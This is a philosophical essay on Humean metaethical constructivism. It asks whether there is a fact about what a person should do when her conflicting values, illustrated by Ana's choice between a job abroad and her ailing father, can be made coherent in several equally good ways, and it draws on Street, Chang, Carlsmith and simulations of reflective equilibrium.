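# When a person's conflicting values can be made coherent in several ways

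## A person's own values as the measure of what they should value

In moral philosophy, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or valuing something. A friend's illness, for example, is a reason to visit. Philosophers have long disagreed about where reasons come from. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what ethical claims are about and what could make them true. Realists hold that some things are worth caring about regardless of what anyone thinks, while constructivists hold that reasons depend on what people already value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* traces the dispute to a puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whose modern form is whether we value things because they have value or they have value because we value them.

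If things have worth because people value them, then the measure of what a person should value is that person's own values, once these are coherent. The idea appeals to people who doubt that there are facts about worth that don't depend on what people value, and to anyone who thinks good advice should start from what the other person cares about. But nearly everyone has values that conflict, which makes the measure harder to apply. It works if there is one best way to reconcile a person's values. When several ways seem equally good, it is unclear whether there is any fact about what the person should do, or anything for a relative, a doctor or an AI system acting on their behalf to discover.

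### Reasons from inside a standpoint

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, has worked out one of the fullest versions of the view. She starts from a person's standpoint, which consists of everything the person values and what those values commit them to. Valuing something here means taking it to matter or to give one a reason, which is more than feeling drawn to it. Someone can crave a third slice of cake and still think the craving gives them no reason to eat it.

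Street gives her formula for a reason in her 2008 article "Constructivism about Reasons". As Guardo quotes it in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, for a fact to be a reason for person A to act is for the judgment that it is one to withstand scrutiny "from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Because the standpoint is A's, the truth of a speaker's advice to A does not depend on the speaker's values. The judgment is tested against A's *other* judgments because it cannot count as support for itself.

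Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains that a judgment withstands scrutiny if it follows from the person's other judgments together with the ordinary facts. The rules for what follows cannot be values brought in from outside. If one of them were "only kind values count", the theory would rest on a value that came from nobody's standpoint. Street answers that the rules are part of valuing itself, much as having a child is part of being a parent. One rule ties ends to means. If a man knows that the last train is the only way to get home before midnight but sees no reason at all to catch it, he does not really judge that he absolutely must be home by then, even if he thinks he does. Another rule excludes taking the same thing to be both a reason and not a reason at once.

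Greif compares Street's view to John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice. When people make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair whatever it turns out to be, and there is no separate standard for checking it. Similarly, on Street's view, a person's reasons are whatever results from applying the rules of valuing to that person's values and the facts.

Her best-known illustration, from a 2010 article, is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else. Ann sees no reason to buy a calculator, but her own values give her one, because a calculator would help her add up the counts from previous days. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) uses the case to separate two claims. Ann has *a* reason to do anything that makes what she values more likely. To say that she *ought* to do something is a stronger claim,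 that her values and beliefs, taken as a whole, require it, or at least that it serves them best. For example, someone far south of Amarillo, Texas, who wants to get there has some reason to start walking north, but ought to drive.

If nothing in Ann's standpoint counts against spending her life counting grass, then she has no reason against it, though the example doesn't imply that this is a worthwhile way to spend a life. Street's constructivism is "Humean", after David Hume, because it holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own standpoint, and that there are no values every standpoint must share. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard agree that reasons come from within, but they argue that anyone who values anything is thereby committed to a common core of morality. The usual test case is a perfectly consistent Caligula who enjoys torturing people above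 all else. Korsgaard can say that he is making a mistake, but Street cannot, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consider this a serious problem for her view. The problem is real, but it concerns people with monstrous values, whereas conflict between values is a problem for decent people too.

### Being wrong by one's own lights

Street's theory derives a person's reasons from their values, but the person can still be wrong about those reasons in two ways. A theory that ruled out such errors would be of little use.

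The simpler kind of mistake about one's own reasons comes from not knowing the facts. Street imagines a simple creature that values only its own survival and comes across a plant it does not know is poisonous. The creature has a reason to leave the plant alone. A traveller who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to board a plane, even if she has not realised that flying is the only way to arrive in time. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, adds that in some cases everybody could be wrong about a person's reasons, since nobody might know the relevant fact. So on this view, there can be a fact about what you should do even if nobody can tell you what it is.

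A person can also be wrong about how much something matters to them. Alex, another of Street's characters, enjoys smoking, cares about his health, and has settled on some trade-off between the two. That trade-off is a judgment, and his other judgments can count against it. If, for example, he badly wants to finish projects in his seventies and has to be well to do so, then he is giving his future health less weight than his own commitments require.

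Greif doubts that the theory can identify this second kind of mistake. Suppose Alex sees all this, says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. He may have underrated his health, or he may have changed his values, in which case he is no longer making a mistake. Greif finds no way to tell the two apart within the theory. That conclusion seems hasty in the ordinary case. If Alex goes on planning for his seventies, saving for them and talking about them, he still holds the judgments that count against his smoking, and one defiant cigarette does not change that. Greif's doubt is more convincing if Alex drops the projects as well. In some cases between these two, it will be hard to say what his standpoint now contains.

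### Which judgment goes deeper

Alex had further values that could settle his trade-off, but Street also considers a case in which two judgments directly conflict. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason, meaning reason enough to settle the matter, to eat the bowl of chili in front of her. She also judges that she has conclusive reason to lead a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Because leading a long and healthy life requires not eating the chili, her judgments together imply that she has conclusive reason to eat it and conclusive reason not to.

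Street's solution is to ask which judgment the woman holds more deeply. Berker's seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) lists two tests of depth: how strongly a person holds the judgment, and how central it is to her web of judgments. For almost anyone, the judgment about a long life is deeper than the one about the chili by both tests. As Levy's *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, that judgment supports many other things the woman takes herself to have reason to do, and they support it in return. Few of her other judgments depend on the one about the chili. So she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

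Few people would dispute that verdict, but Berker and Greif object to the rule behind it. Street defends the rule on the grounds that we are asking about *this* woman's reasons, and that she is, in an important sense, constituted by her strongest and most central values. Berker replies in a handout that this defence assumes that who a person is fixes what she has reason to do, which is a substantive claim that nobody accepts merely by valuing something. Greif reaches a similar conclusion using the example of Joe, a smoker who cares more about his health than about cigarettes, yet reasons from the cigarettes first and concludes that he need not live long. Greif thinks Joe is valuing badly but still valuing, so "deeper judgments first" cannot be one of the rules that come with valuing as such.

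Both objections damage Street's claim that her theory assumes no values of its own. They are much weaker evidence that the rule gives bad answers, and someone who cared only about the answers could still adopt it as a sensible assumption. Even then, the rule would not settle every conflict. A person may feel one commitment fiercely while most of her life is organised around another, and the rule gives no way to weigh strength against centrality. Greif raises the case of a closeted lesbian whose single strong value conflicts with several weaker ones, including her religion and her fear of rejection, and asks what it would mean for the weaker values to be stronger together. Two judgments can also go equally deep. Levy gives the trivial example of choosing between soup and salad, and objects that Street's theory would leave the diner with no reason to order either.

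Street comes closest to addressing a conflict that depth does not settle in a remark that Greif reports from the 2008 article. When two of a person's judgments exclude each other, the one considered first eliminates the other, so the order of consideration determines which reasons result. Street thinks the correct order is deepest first. She holds that if the result depended on an arbitrary choice of order, there would be no fact about what the person's reasons are. The depth rule is meant to prevent this by supplying an order that isn't arbitrary. But when two judgments are equally deep, the rule supplies no order, and any order one picks is arbitrary. Street's own reasoning then seems to imply that there is no fact about what the person's reasons are in such a case.

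That is indeterminacy: the absence of any fact that settles a question, as opposed to a fact nobody knows.

### Ana's choice

Suppose Ana values her work and being near her ailing father. An employer abroad has offered her a post that would let her do the best work of her life. She can take the post, turn it down and stay near her father, or split the year, with half the post and half the visits. She can also give up both and move somewhere else for reasons unrelated to either.

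A person can coherently value two things that favor different choices. Ana is incoherent because she makes two judgments that cannot both be true. When she thinks about her work, she judges that she has conclusive reason to do it as well as she can, which means going. When she thinks about her father, she judges that she has conclusive reason to be with him, which means staying. A coherent resolution drops, ranks or weights her conflicting values so that they no longer conflict. She should go if she ranks her work higher and stay if she ranks her father higher. If she gives each about the same weight, splitting the year may be the best choice.

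Suppose too that the usual remedies fail. Ana knows what the doctors know about her father and what the employer knows about the post, so she doesn't lack information, as the woman with the chili did. She also has no settled view about how to trade work against family, so her other values can't confirm or correct one, as Alex's could. And neither commitment is deeper than the other. Her work has been part of most of what she has done since she was twenty, and her father was part of everything before that and much of what came after.

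Jean-Paul Sartre described the classic case of this kind. During the German occupation of France, a student asked him for advice because he was torn between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French forces. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose. Ana has less at stake and can compromise, so her case is more like the ones most people face.

Her problem can now go into a single argument:

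1. What Ana should do depends on her standpoint, once it is coherent.
2. There are several ways to make it coherent, and nothing in her standpoint makes any of them better than the rest.
3. Those ways give different answers about the post.
4. So nothing settles whether she should take it.

A choice of this sort, on which a person's equally good coherent resolutions give different answers, is an open choice.

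Step 1 is constructivism, which a realist will reject. The realist thinks there may be a fact about whether Ana's work or time with her father is worth more, even if nothing in Ana reflects it. A Kantian accepts step 1 but expects every coherent standpoint to share some moral conclusions. Those might well forbid Ana to abandon her father, but it is harder to believe that they settle whether she should spend six months of the year with him or twelve. The Humean is in a more awkward position, with neither independent facts nor shared conclusions to appeal to. In the comparison with fair bets, two gamblers could have ended the evening with different sums, and each distribution would have been fair, but the bets they actually made determined which one came about. Ana's values and the rules for resolving their conflicts also allow several outcomes, but no actual process has selected one.

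The argument depends mostly on step 2. A critic can say that one of Ana's commitments is surely slightly deeper than the other, so there is an answer and she just doesn't know it. Or the critic can say that going and staying are related in some way other than "better", "worse" or "equal". Ruth Chang proposes one such relation, which she calls parity.

Step 4 allows that Ana has reasons on both sides. In Schwartz and Velasco's weak sense of the word, she has a reason to go, since going makes her best work more likely, and a reason to stay, since staying keeps her near her father. The step denies only that there is a fact about which reason outweighs the other. Their account already allows something similar in the simpler case of a tie, where a person's values require her to take one of two options but neither one in particular.

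## How one set of values can have several coherent resolutions

The argument about Ana assumes her values can be made coherent in several equally good ways. A conflict doesn't guarantee this. The woman with the chili also had contradictory judgments, but there was only one sensible way to resolve them. Two resolutions of the same conflict can differ because they give up different values or weight the values differently, or because the person reflects in a different order or uses a different method of reflection.

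### Why conflicting values require too much

Schwartz and Velasco define when a person's values require an action. They describe the person by a set of plans and beliefs. Ann's set contains the plan to count blades of grass and the beliefs that she needs a calculator to do it and that she can buy one. A set *practically entails* an action if the person performs it in every possible world (every complete way that things might go) where all her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans. Ann buys a calculator in every such world, so she ought to buy one.

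The definition breaks down for Ana. There is no possible world in which she carries out her plans for both her work and her father and her beliefs about what each requires are true, because she would have to live in two countries at once. "In every such world, Ana goes" is therefore true, but only because there is no such world in which it could be false. "In every such world, Ana stays" is true for the same reason, and so is the same claim about any other action. Schwartz and Velasco don't discuss this case, but by their definition she ought to do all of these things and ought not to do any of them.

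They also sketch a definition that uses rules instead of possible worlds. On this definition, a person ought to do whatever follows from her plans and beliefs by valid rules of practical reasoning, such as the rule for inferring the necessary means from an end. If that were the only rule, Ana would not reach the conclusion about the trombone, but she would still conclude both that she is to go and that she is to stay.

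Schwartz and Velasco's looser definition works better when values conflict, though they introduce it because a person's values rarely entail one particular action. The traveller to Amarillo could also walk or take the bus, so her plan does not strictly entail driving, yet she ought to drive if that is best by her own standards of convenience and safety. They therefore suppose that a function ranks her options by how well each one serves her values and beliefs taken together. She ought to do whatever all the top-ranked options have in common. A ranking can work even when no option satisfies every value, because it only compares the options with each other.

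What Ana ought to do now depends on the ranking function. Schwartz and Velasco's example counts how many of the person's strong values an option satisfies. Going satisfies one of Ana's two, staying satisfies the other, and splitting the year satisfies neither in full. Going and staying tie for first place, so she ought to do one or the other. But a function that gave credit for partly satisfying a value might put splitting the year first. Schwartz and Velasco expect the function to be imprecise. They insist only that some rough ranking is implicit in deliberation and that it is independent of the values it ranks. This independence is awkward for a Humean, because if the ranking does not come from Ana's values, something else has to make it hers. A trade-off between work and family that she had reached by deliberating could do that, but she has never reached one.

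### Which value to give up

The simplest way to remove a contradiction is to drop one of the judgments that produce it. To see how many ways there are of doing this, it helps to give Ana a third value that has nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose she judges that she has conclusive reason

- to do her work as well as she can (W),
- to be with her father (F), and
- to repay the money she borrowed from her sister (D).

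The facts are that W requires the post, F requires staying, and she can repay her sister from either salary. She can't drop any of these facts, so she can remove only values.

Three values give eight possible subsets, counting the empty one. The two that contain both W and F are inconsistent with the facts. The other six are consistent, but some of them give up more than the conflict requires. The empty subset, for example, removes Ana's conflict by discarding all her values, and nobody would call that a resolution. It is therefore natural to consider only the largest consistent subsets, meaning those to which she cannot restore any discarded value without restoring the contradiction. Bas van Fraassen used a similar method in 1973 to make sense of conflicting obligations, and John Horty later developed it.

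Ana has exactly two largest consistent subsets. She repays her sister under both, but she goes abroad under the one containing W and D and stays under the one containing F and D. Consistency does not determine which subset she should adopt, even together with the rule that she should keep as much as she can.

A set can be "largest" without having the most members, so if one value conflicts with two others that are compatible with each other, the one and the pair both qualify. Preferring the pair because it has more members is a poor way to break such deadlocks, since the count depends on how somebody wrote the list. Ana's attachment to her father could be listed as one value or as three: keeping him company, driving him to the hospital, and being there for Sunday lunch. It would be strange if she ought to stay because someone had used the longer version. This leaves unanswered Greif's question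 about how several weak values could be stronger together than one strong value.

The two subsets also create a difficulty for some theories of what a person is. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends Humean constructivism and proposes that we think of an agent as the coherent set of her values. Ana has two such sets, equally large and equally hers, so the proposal needs a further criterion for which of them is Ana.

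### How much weight each value gets

Neither subset supports splitting the year, because half a post does not satisfy W and half the visits do not satisfy F. Compromise becomes possible only if Ana stops treating both reasons as conclusive. If she instead judges that she has a strong reason to do her best work and another to be with her father, the contradiction disappears and she can keep both values. She then has to decide how much weight to give each.

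Suppose we score each option from 0 to 1 by how well it serves each value. Going scores 1 for work and 0 for her father. Staying scores 0 and 1. Moving somewhere else for unrelated reasons scores 0 on both. Splitting the year scores, say, 0.6 on each, since she would do some of the best work and be there for some of the worst months. Let *w* be the weight on work and 1 − *w* the weight on her father. The totals are then

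- going: *w*
- staying: 1 − *w*
- splitting the year: 0.6, whatever *w* is
- moving elsewhere: 0.

Going is best if *w* is above 0.6, staying is best if it is below 0.4, and splitting the year is best in between.

An admissible weighting is a way of ranking the importance of a person's values, by degree, that their standpoint does not rule out. A choice is open only when different admissible weightings favor different options. Ana's standpoint surely rules out some weightings, since she would not leave her father for a slightly nicer office or give up her career to spare him one lonely afternoon. If these and similar judgments exclude weights below 0.3 and above 0.7, then going, staying and splitting the year are each best on some admissible weighting, and her choice is open. If her judgments excluded everything outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, there would still be infinitely many admissible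 weightings, but splitting the year would be best on all of them, so her choice would not be open.

The result also depends heavily on the details of the compromise. If half a post were worth much less than half of a whole one, and the same were true of the visits, splitting the year might score 0.4 on each value and would then not be best at any weight. But Ana's standpoint doesn't require her to add up weighted scores at all. If she thought it worse to neglect one value completely than to serve both poorly, she might prefer the split year even at 0.4.

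### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

So far we have held Ana's judgments fixed while looking for ways to fit them together, but in practice people revise their judgments as they go. The best-known account of how to do this is reflective equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Nelson Goodman and got its name from John Rawls. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes how a person starts with her initial commitments on a subject and tries to systematise them with a theory or a few principles. Where the commitments and the theory conflict, she adjusts each to the other until they fit.

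Critics have long complained that this back-and-forth could end in many different places. For decades nobody could say how often, because nobody had described the method precisely enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into something a computer can run. Their model represents a subject as a small pool of sentences and their negations, linked by valid arguments. The simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of sentences that serve as her principles. A formula scores each combination of the two:

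*Z* = *α*<sub>A</sub> · account + *α*<sub>S</sub> · systematicity + *α*<sub>F</sub> · faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how closely she has stuck to her initial commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

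One worked example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. Someone who begins by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 has not contradicted herself, but no simple principle covers everything she accepts. If she adopts sentence 1 as her theory, she has to reject 6 and give up 7, whereas if she adopts sentence 2, she has to reject 4 and give up 3. The two outcomes are symmetric and have the same score, so the program chooses between them at random. If she starts out denying 6 instead of accepting it, the symmetry disappears and sentence 1 scores higher.

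In another example, the starting commitments are 2, 3, 4 and 5, which contradict each other because 2 implies that 4 is false. The single best outcome in the model is to give up 2 and keep the rest. So a contradictory set of commitments can have one best resolution, even though a consistent set can have two.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured how common the second situation is. Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each with seven sentences, and gave each network two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 runs. Whenever two adjustments scored equally well, the program followed both. Freivogel counted only full equilibria, which have the highest score available and a theory that implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium,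 10,440 (about 77%) led to exactly one and 3,181 (about 23%) led to more than one. Four other settings of the weights gave similar results, with between 78% and 83% of such starting points leading to exactly one.

The study shows that the best result need not be unique, even when the starting commitments, the weights and the procedure are all fixed. The 23% figure is not an estimate of how often human conflicts have several resolutions, because the model's sentences have no content and only an exact tie between numerical scores can split a run. Perhaps real values seldom tie exactly. But the model gives its simulated person advantages that Ana lacks, such as precise weights, a complete list of what follows from what, and a fixed procedure. Freivogel also notes that a realistic application could easily involve more than a hundred sentences, with many more chances for ties.

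### The order of reflection

Freivogel's program compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, each time it makes an adjustment. People can't do this. They change their minds about one or two things at a time, and an early change can affect which later ones look attractive.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants, including two "piecemeal" ones that consider only a restricted set of changes at each step. Their chapter *Full RE States* reports how many branches the runs produced. In one piecemeal variant, branches ended 1,303,077 times but at only 228,122 different end points, not counting repeats from the same start. The matching variant with the wider search had almost no repeats, with 313,002 endings at 312,783 end points. In this pair, revising in small steps therefore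 produced many more branches, but most of them ended at the same points as others. The other piecemeal variant reached more end points than its counterpart, 588,236 against 458,147. Freivogel and Cacean warn that the behaviour of all four models depends heavily on the set-up, and they draw no general conclusion about which performs better.

Some of these end points are worse than others. A person who revises one judgment at a time can get stuck in a position that she would improve on if she could see all the alternatives. In a random sample of 500 starting points, Beisbart and colleagues found that the process ended below the highest available score in 5% of cases. If Ana would decide to stay only because she happened to think about it just after a friend's funeral, that may be a mistake she could correct by thinking about it again in a month. The order of reflection makes her choice open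 only if different orders lead to different conclusions and none of them involves a mistake.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that this can happen even to someone who ends up knowing everything. He examines a view similar to Street's, on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some ideal process of reflection. That process usually includes acquiring full information, and Carlsmith points out that she has to acquire it in some order. She might read a certain novel before or after having a certain experience, and she could end up with very different values depending on which came first, even if she eventually does both.

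Ana could spend the spring working at the employer's laboratory and the summer looking after her father, or the reverse. By autumn she could remember both experiences in detail, but she might interpret the second in light of the first. Looking after her father might feel like an interruption if she had started at the laboratory, while the laboratory might feel like an escape if she had started with him, and neither order seems to be the correct one.

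A critic could reply that Ana's values will have changed by autumn, so her verdict then reflects a new standpoint and not the one she has now. That must sometimes be right. But the critic needs a way to distinguish reflection that works out what someone's values imply from reflection that replaces them, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always a difference. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular slot in its program. One could make the robot better informed and then check the slot to see whether the goal had changed. People have no such slot. Their values, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and reflection is supposed to determine what their values are in the first place.

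For the same reason, Carlsmith thinks that knowing more will not by itself settle a conflict between two basic values. Information can reveal that an apparent conflict rests on a false belief. If Ana learned that her father was planning to move abroad himself, her problem would vanish. But on a Humean view, no one can work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Ana can't work out from what she knows now how to rank two things she values for their own sake, then, Carlsmith argues, she couldn't do so with complete knowledge either. The argument shows that complete knowledge isn't guaranteed to settle the conflict, but a person who saw all the facts vividly might still find that one value mattered more to her.

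### The method of reflection

If Ana's conclusion depends on how she reflects, she might look for the best way to reflect. Beisbart and colleagues faced this question when they had to choose the weights in their formula. They could not define a best outcome without saying how much fit, systematicity and faithfulness each matter, and they found almost no guidance in the earlier literature. They suggest that the method itself may require certain weights, that the right weights may vary with the subject and the context, or that the choice may be up to the person.

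The chapter *Consistency*, on the later simulations by Freivogel and Cacean, reports that when simulated people started with contradictory commitments, between 36% and 58% of the end points they reached were still contradictory, depending on the variant. In two of the variants, the contradictions always disappeared when fitting the theory had more weight than staying faithful to the starting commitments, and never disappeared when it had less. A person who puts loyalty to her first judgments above everything else may therefore not reach a coherent resolution.

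Different methods can give the same answer. Beisbart and colleagues found that the results of their worked examples stayed the same over a whole region of weights around the ones they had chosen, so being unsure about the exact weights within that region would not matter. The choice of method matters when plausible methods disagree, as they easily might for Ana. If she gives most weight to her reactions to particular cases, she may find the thought of her father alone in hospital impossible to accept and build her principles around that reaction. If she gives more weight to having simple principles that apply to everyone, she may decide that parents should not expect their adult children to give up their careers, and treat the image of her father in hospital as powerful but misleading.

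Simple theories often turn out to be true in science, but Carlsmith questions whether this supports the second method. Physicists are justified in favoring simplicity because it helps them find a truth that was already there. That justification is missing if reflection creates the answer instead of discovering it.

Letting Ana choose the method herself may not settle the matter, because she may be as torn about methods as she is about the post. Carlsmith compares asking which method she would choose by the best method to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure. He adds that even if she clearly preferred one method, it isn't obvious why her opinions about how to reflect should overrule her opinions about her father, since both are among her values. If her preferred method required her to give up something she cherished, she could reasonably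 take that as evidence against the method.

She could also ask which method she would endorse after more reflection, but she would need a method for that reflection too, and so on without end. Carlsmith allows that all these paths might converge on one answer if a person followed them far enough, though nobody has shown that they would. He is inclined to tolerate some indeterminacy and to treat part of the task as creating a self rather than finding one.

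### Whether coherence is too cheap

If values can be made coherent in so many ways, one may suspect that a person could use coherence to justify anything. Bertrand Russell raised an objection of this kind in 1906 against the theory that a statement is true if it coheres with a whole system of others. Bishop Stubbs, a respectable historian, died of natural causes. But someone could invent a coherent set of falsehoods, as in a good novel, that includes "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", so coherence alone doesn't show which system is true.

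The philosopher Ralph Walker gives the standard reply on behalf of the coherence theory, which is that the theory is about coherence among beliefs people actually hold. Nobody holds the beliefs in the novel, so they don't count. A constructivist would like to say the same about values. A life of counting grass doesn't resolve Ana's conflict, even if it is coherent, because she doesn't value counting grass.

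Hussain argues in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* (2012) that some constructivists are not entitled to this reply. His target is the view that every claim about reasons or values is true only because a suitable procedure would produce it. On this view, the claim that Bishop Stubbs was irrational amounts only to the claim that the right procedure would yield that verdict. But this second claim is itself partly about reasons or values, since it says what people would conclude if they reasoned *properly*. So it amounts only to the claim that the procedure would yield it, and the series never ends. One can build a parallel series for the claim that Bishop Stubbs was *not* irrational. In both, the truth of each step consists only in the truth of the next. Hussain concludes that nothing makes one series hold and not the other. Appealing to the values that people actually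 hold does not help if the claim that they hold them belongs to the same series.

Hussain worries that the bishop would turn out both rational and irrational, or neither, for everyone. He says this is not a complaint about relativism. It also differs from Ana's problem, because she has two resolutions as a result of her particular values, whereas in Hussain's argument nothing would determine whether any claim about reasons is true.

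A constructivist can avoid the objection by letting the series end in ordinary psychological facts. Ana cares about her father, for example, and no procedure has to establish that fact. Hussain accepts this reply, but says the view then reduces values to facts of another kind and is no longer the new type of theory that some constructivists hoped for. Schwartz and Velasco appear to take roughly this approach. On their account, what a person ought to do depends on her attitudes and what they entail, and they say explicitly that facts about entailment are not claims about what anyone ought to do. Someone who wants guidance for Ana has little reason to mind that the theory is not a new type.

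To test how much fixing the starting values in this way narrows the possible outcomes, Freivogel ran the model on 30 of the random networks, using all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each. In the typical network, 870 of the starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Much of this narrowing came from the demand for systematicity. The typical number of equilibria fell to 16 when systematicity had a high weight and rose to 55 when it had a low one.

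In every network, each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and denied in at least one other. So for any claim, there was some starting point from which a person could end up justified in believing it. This result combines all possible starting points. Freivogel also checked, for each starting point separately, whether every sentence was accepted in some of its equilibria and denied in others. That happened in 8 out of 30,879 cases, so a person's initial commitments almost always limit which sentences they can justifiably accept or deny.

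These figures support the constructivist's reply, but only for methods that keep some connection with where the person began. Carlsmith describes what happens without that connection. Someone who brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips could probably also convince her that the brainwashing was when she finally saw clearly. Her new values would be coherent, and she would approve of the process that produced them. "Self-ratification is too cheap", he writes. Ana can reject that process because it ignores what she values now. She can't make the same objection to a process that leads her to the post or one that leads her to stay, because both start from something she already cares about.

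## Telling a missing fact from an unknown one

Ana's choice is open only if nothing in her standpoint makes one resolution better than the others. So far we have only assumed this, and her friends can't tell whether it is true because they see only that she keeps changing her mind. People waver because they don't know what they value, have made a mistake, haven't finished thinking, or have options that are exactly tied. They can also waver because there is no fact about which option is better for them. More information can help someone who doesn't know what they value, but it can't supply a fact that doesn't exist, so anyone advising Ana needs a way to tell these conditions apart.

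### Five reasons for being unable to decide

Someone who doesn't know her own values may have a definite preference that she has never noticed. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a general test for ignorance, which is to ask whether the choice would still be difficult if she had perfect knowledge of everything relevant, including what matters. Nobody can run that test in full, but Ana can run parts of it. She can look back at what she did when her work and her father clashed before, or notice how she feels when the employer seems about to withdraw the offer. If the evidence all points towards her father, she ranked him higher all along without knowing it. But suppose the evidence is mixed, and she has missed about as many of his birthdays as conferences, and when the offer seems lost she is relieved on Monday and miserable on Tuesday.

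A mistaken person has an opinion that her own commitments contradict. Ana could be wrong that her values leave the choice open. Perhaps she promised her father last winter that she would stay until his operation, and has not connected the promise with the post. We can test this by reminding her. If she agrees that the promise settles the choice, she was mistaken by her own standards, as Alex was about smoking. If neither she nor anyone who knows her can find such a commitment, there is no reason to suspect this kind of mistake.

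A person's deliberation is unfinished if more thought, starting from the values she already has, would change her view. The usual sign is that her view is still changing. If she ruled out one option last week and thought of a new one this morning, it is too early to call the choice open. Ana's deliberation is less complete by this test, because she has never worked out how to trade off work against family.

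Two options are exactly tied if they are equally good, like two identical tins of soup. Improving one of them slightly tests for a tie. A small discount on one tin should settle which to buy, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

Indeterminacy has no comparable test, because nobody can observe the absence of a fact. It has to be inferred by ruling out the other explanations: the person knows the relevant facts, reminders don't change her view, further thought no longer changes anything, and a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. The conclusion is always provisional, because she may later remember something relevant, such as a promise.

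### A slightly better post

The test for ties is the core of what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces it to Ronald de Sousa and notes that Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later took it up. Her own example compares a career in law with one in philosophy and then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. For Ana, the argument runs:

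1. Going is not better than staying, and staying is not better than going.
2. Going with an extra £1,000 a year is better than going without it.
3. Going with the extra £1,000 is still not better than staying.
4. So going and staying are not equally good.

The second premise only has to be true by Ana's own standards. If she doesn't care about money, the employer can offer her a slightly better microscope. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is plausible because £1,000 seems too little to settle whether she should leave her father. The conclusion follows because if the original post were exactly as good as staying, the improved post would be better than staying.

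None of this requires values independent of Ana. Chang points out that the argument works even if a comparison is only a preference, so a Humean can read "better" as "ranked higher from Ana's standpoint".

With the weights introduced earlier, an improvement to one option can leave the choice unsettled. Ignoring the split year, going scores *w*, the weight on work, and staying scores 1 − *w*, where *w* can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose a better microscope raises the post's score for work from 1 to 1.05. Going is now worth 1.05*w*, which beats staying only if *w* is above about 0.49, so staying still wins on the lower weights. To win on every admissible weight, the post would have to score more than about 2.33. If her standpoint fixed *w* at exactly 0.5, any improvement would be enough. The size of the improvement needed to settle the choice therefore roughly measures how much her standpoint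 leaves unsettled.

### Whether Ana is only uncertain

One objection is that £1,000 would also fail to settle the matter for someone who simply doesn't know which option is better. If Ana suspects that one option is much better but can't tell which, a slightly higher salary leaves her just as unsure. She could then conclude that she can't tell whether going is better, but not that it isn't. Chang calls this objection simple but powerful, and thinks earlier defenders of the argument had not answered it.

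Chang first replies with a case where it is hard to believe that you simply don't know which option is better. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. There seems to be nothing left for you to find out, and your own judgment has authority about what tastes better to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may fade before you taste the tea, which he said had happened to him with whiskies. Chang therefore offers a second example, of two dresses that you can see side by side.

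A sceptic can accept this for drinks and dresses but deny it for careers. If Street is right, Ana's case falls in between. Her reasons depend on her own judgments, which gives her more authority over them than a realist would allow. But her reasons also depend on what those judgments imply, and she can be wrong about that.

Chang's next reply uses a case without such authority. An appointments committee has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. Its members read everything, argue for weeks, consult colleagues around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, rather than a mere failure to find a winner. Anyone who insists that there must be a winner or an exact tie has to explain why careful people so often make the same error. But this challenge doesn't prove much, because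 a committee can feel that it has finished and still have missed something.

She also gives a version that doesn't rely on any particular comparison. One career starts out clearly worse than another, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some point the career must be neither better nor worse. It can't be equal to the other either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. The reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, which concludes that a man with no hair isn't bald because losing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang denies that her argument is a sorites, but the resemblance is a reason for caution.

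On a Humean view, the sceptic must also explain what the unknown fact about Ana would consist in. A realist can say that one life is simply worth more than the other, but a Humean can appeal only to Ana's values and their implications. If her memories, feelings and plans don't favor either option, it is hard to see what could make it true that the right weight on her work is 0.53. The sceptic can reply that her dispositions fix an exact weight too finely for anyone to detect, much as some philosophers think ordinary usage fixes the exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. That position is coherent, but there is no evidence that her dispositions are that precise.

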